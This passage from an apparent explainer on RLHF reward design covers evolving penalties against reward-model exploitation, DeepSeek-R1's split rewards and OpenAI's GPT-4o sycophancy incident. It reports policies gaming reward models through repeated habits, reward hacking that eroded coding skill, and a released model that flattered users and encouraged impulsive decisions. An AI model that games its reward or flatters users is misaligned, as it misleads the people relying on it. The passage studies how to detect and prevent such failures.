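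1. A large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores, a note of which ones training is reinforcing, and the current penalties.
2. It looks for a habit that the reward model seems to favour and that appears in answers to at least two prompts, and it writes a description of the habit.
3. A second pass discards the new penalty if an existing one already covers it. At most one penalty joins the list each time.
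4. A smaller model judges every new answer against the whole list. Penalties that no sampled answer triggers drop off it.

The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 if not, and λ is 0.5. If opening with "Okay" raises the reward model's score by 0.3, the penalty turns that into a loss of 0.2. If it raises the score by 0.8, the model still gains 0.3 and the habit can survive. The same λ applied to both reward models in the experiments, although their average scores late in training were about 1 and 12, so 0.5 may have been a far stronger penalty on one than on the other.

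#### What the policy had learned to exploit

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For counselling, the reward model came from psychologists' preferences between replies to patients. For fiction, it came from human preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
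|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model's score was higher without the penalties on both tasks, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting it. Stopping early would have avoided much of the decline, but even the best checkpoint without penalties was worse than the final one with them. GLM 5.2 had also graded the counselling benchmark, and it might have favoured replies that followed its own penalties. With Kimi K3 as judge instead, the gap was just as clear (3.54 against 4.06).

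Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum where the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a person comparing two replies has little reason to mark it down. Pairwise labels therefore can't capture the problem, which is the repetition across thousands of replies.

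#### Retraining the reward model instead

Baldo and colleagues also used the discovered habits to try to improve the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good answer free of the listed habits and an answer showing at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test labels barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained with it improved at first and then declined as before, with mostly different exploits. Training on conversations of several turns, where the reward model could detect repetition in earlier replies, didn't prevent the decline either.

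The proposing model can only write penalties for habits that have already appeared and that it flags as faults. GLM 5.2 is unlikely to write a penalty for a bias it shares with the reward model. The experiments covered one task at a time. Running a judge on every answer also increases the compute needed for training.

### DeepSeek-R1: a different reward for each kind of prompt

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of combined rewards in a large model. The researchers first trained a version using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and format. It became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through several more stages of training, the last of which used both rule-based rewards and reward models.

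In that stage, the prompt determines which reward applies:

- On mathematics, coding and logic problems, the model earns rule-based rewards.
- On general requests, it earns a reward model's score plus a rule-based reward for format. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, each on its own set of prompts.
- On both kinds, it earns an extra term equal to the share of words in its reasoning that are in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this term slightly lowered coding performance, but the researchers kept it because people find the result easier to read.

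The checker and the reward model never score the same answer, so no one has to decide how to weigh correctness against helpfulness. But the checker can't correct the reward model's errors on general requests.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the training data for the helpfulness model. It judged each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs whose average scores clearly differed. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

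The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards applied only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues had found that longer training with the helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Separating the rewards by prompt didn't protect the coding skill, since the same network writes both kinds of answer.

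The last stage mainly improved answers to general prompts. On two tests judged by a language model, scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (Arena-Hard). The score on a mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from the training data's similarity to the test, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

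### Practice since DeepSeek-R1

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe. Not all developers in 2026 include a preference reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkers alone. Every prompt in Mellum 2's training set had a clear programmatic test, and its developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

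Baldo and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained recent models on open-ended tasks using language-model judges with written criteria instead of preference reward models, as was done for Kimi K2. These criteria resemble OpenAI's propositions, except that developers often write them for each task or even each prompt. The judge now combines the designed and learned parts of the reward. People or models write the criteria, and the judge's training determines how it applies them to a particular answer. Baldo and colleagues think preference models are still worth having because anything missing from the criteria goes unrewarded.

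Checkable tasks can also have several reward terms. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and cites 2026 work from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi. The developer must again decide how much weight to give each extra term.

### How an added reward made GPT-4o sycophantic

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

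According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written guidelines and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it has not published the weights or an experiment that isolates the new signal's effect.

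Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but small effects can add up. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 towards the flattering answer. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 0.3 higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher and training begins to reinforce it, which tests of one change at a time would not reveal.

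OpenAI's other tests missed the problem too. It had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its standard evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI measures success in such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the trial was likely to share the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.
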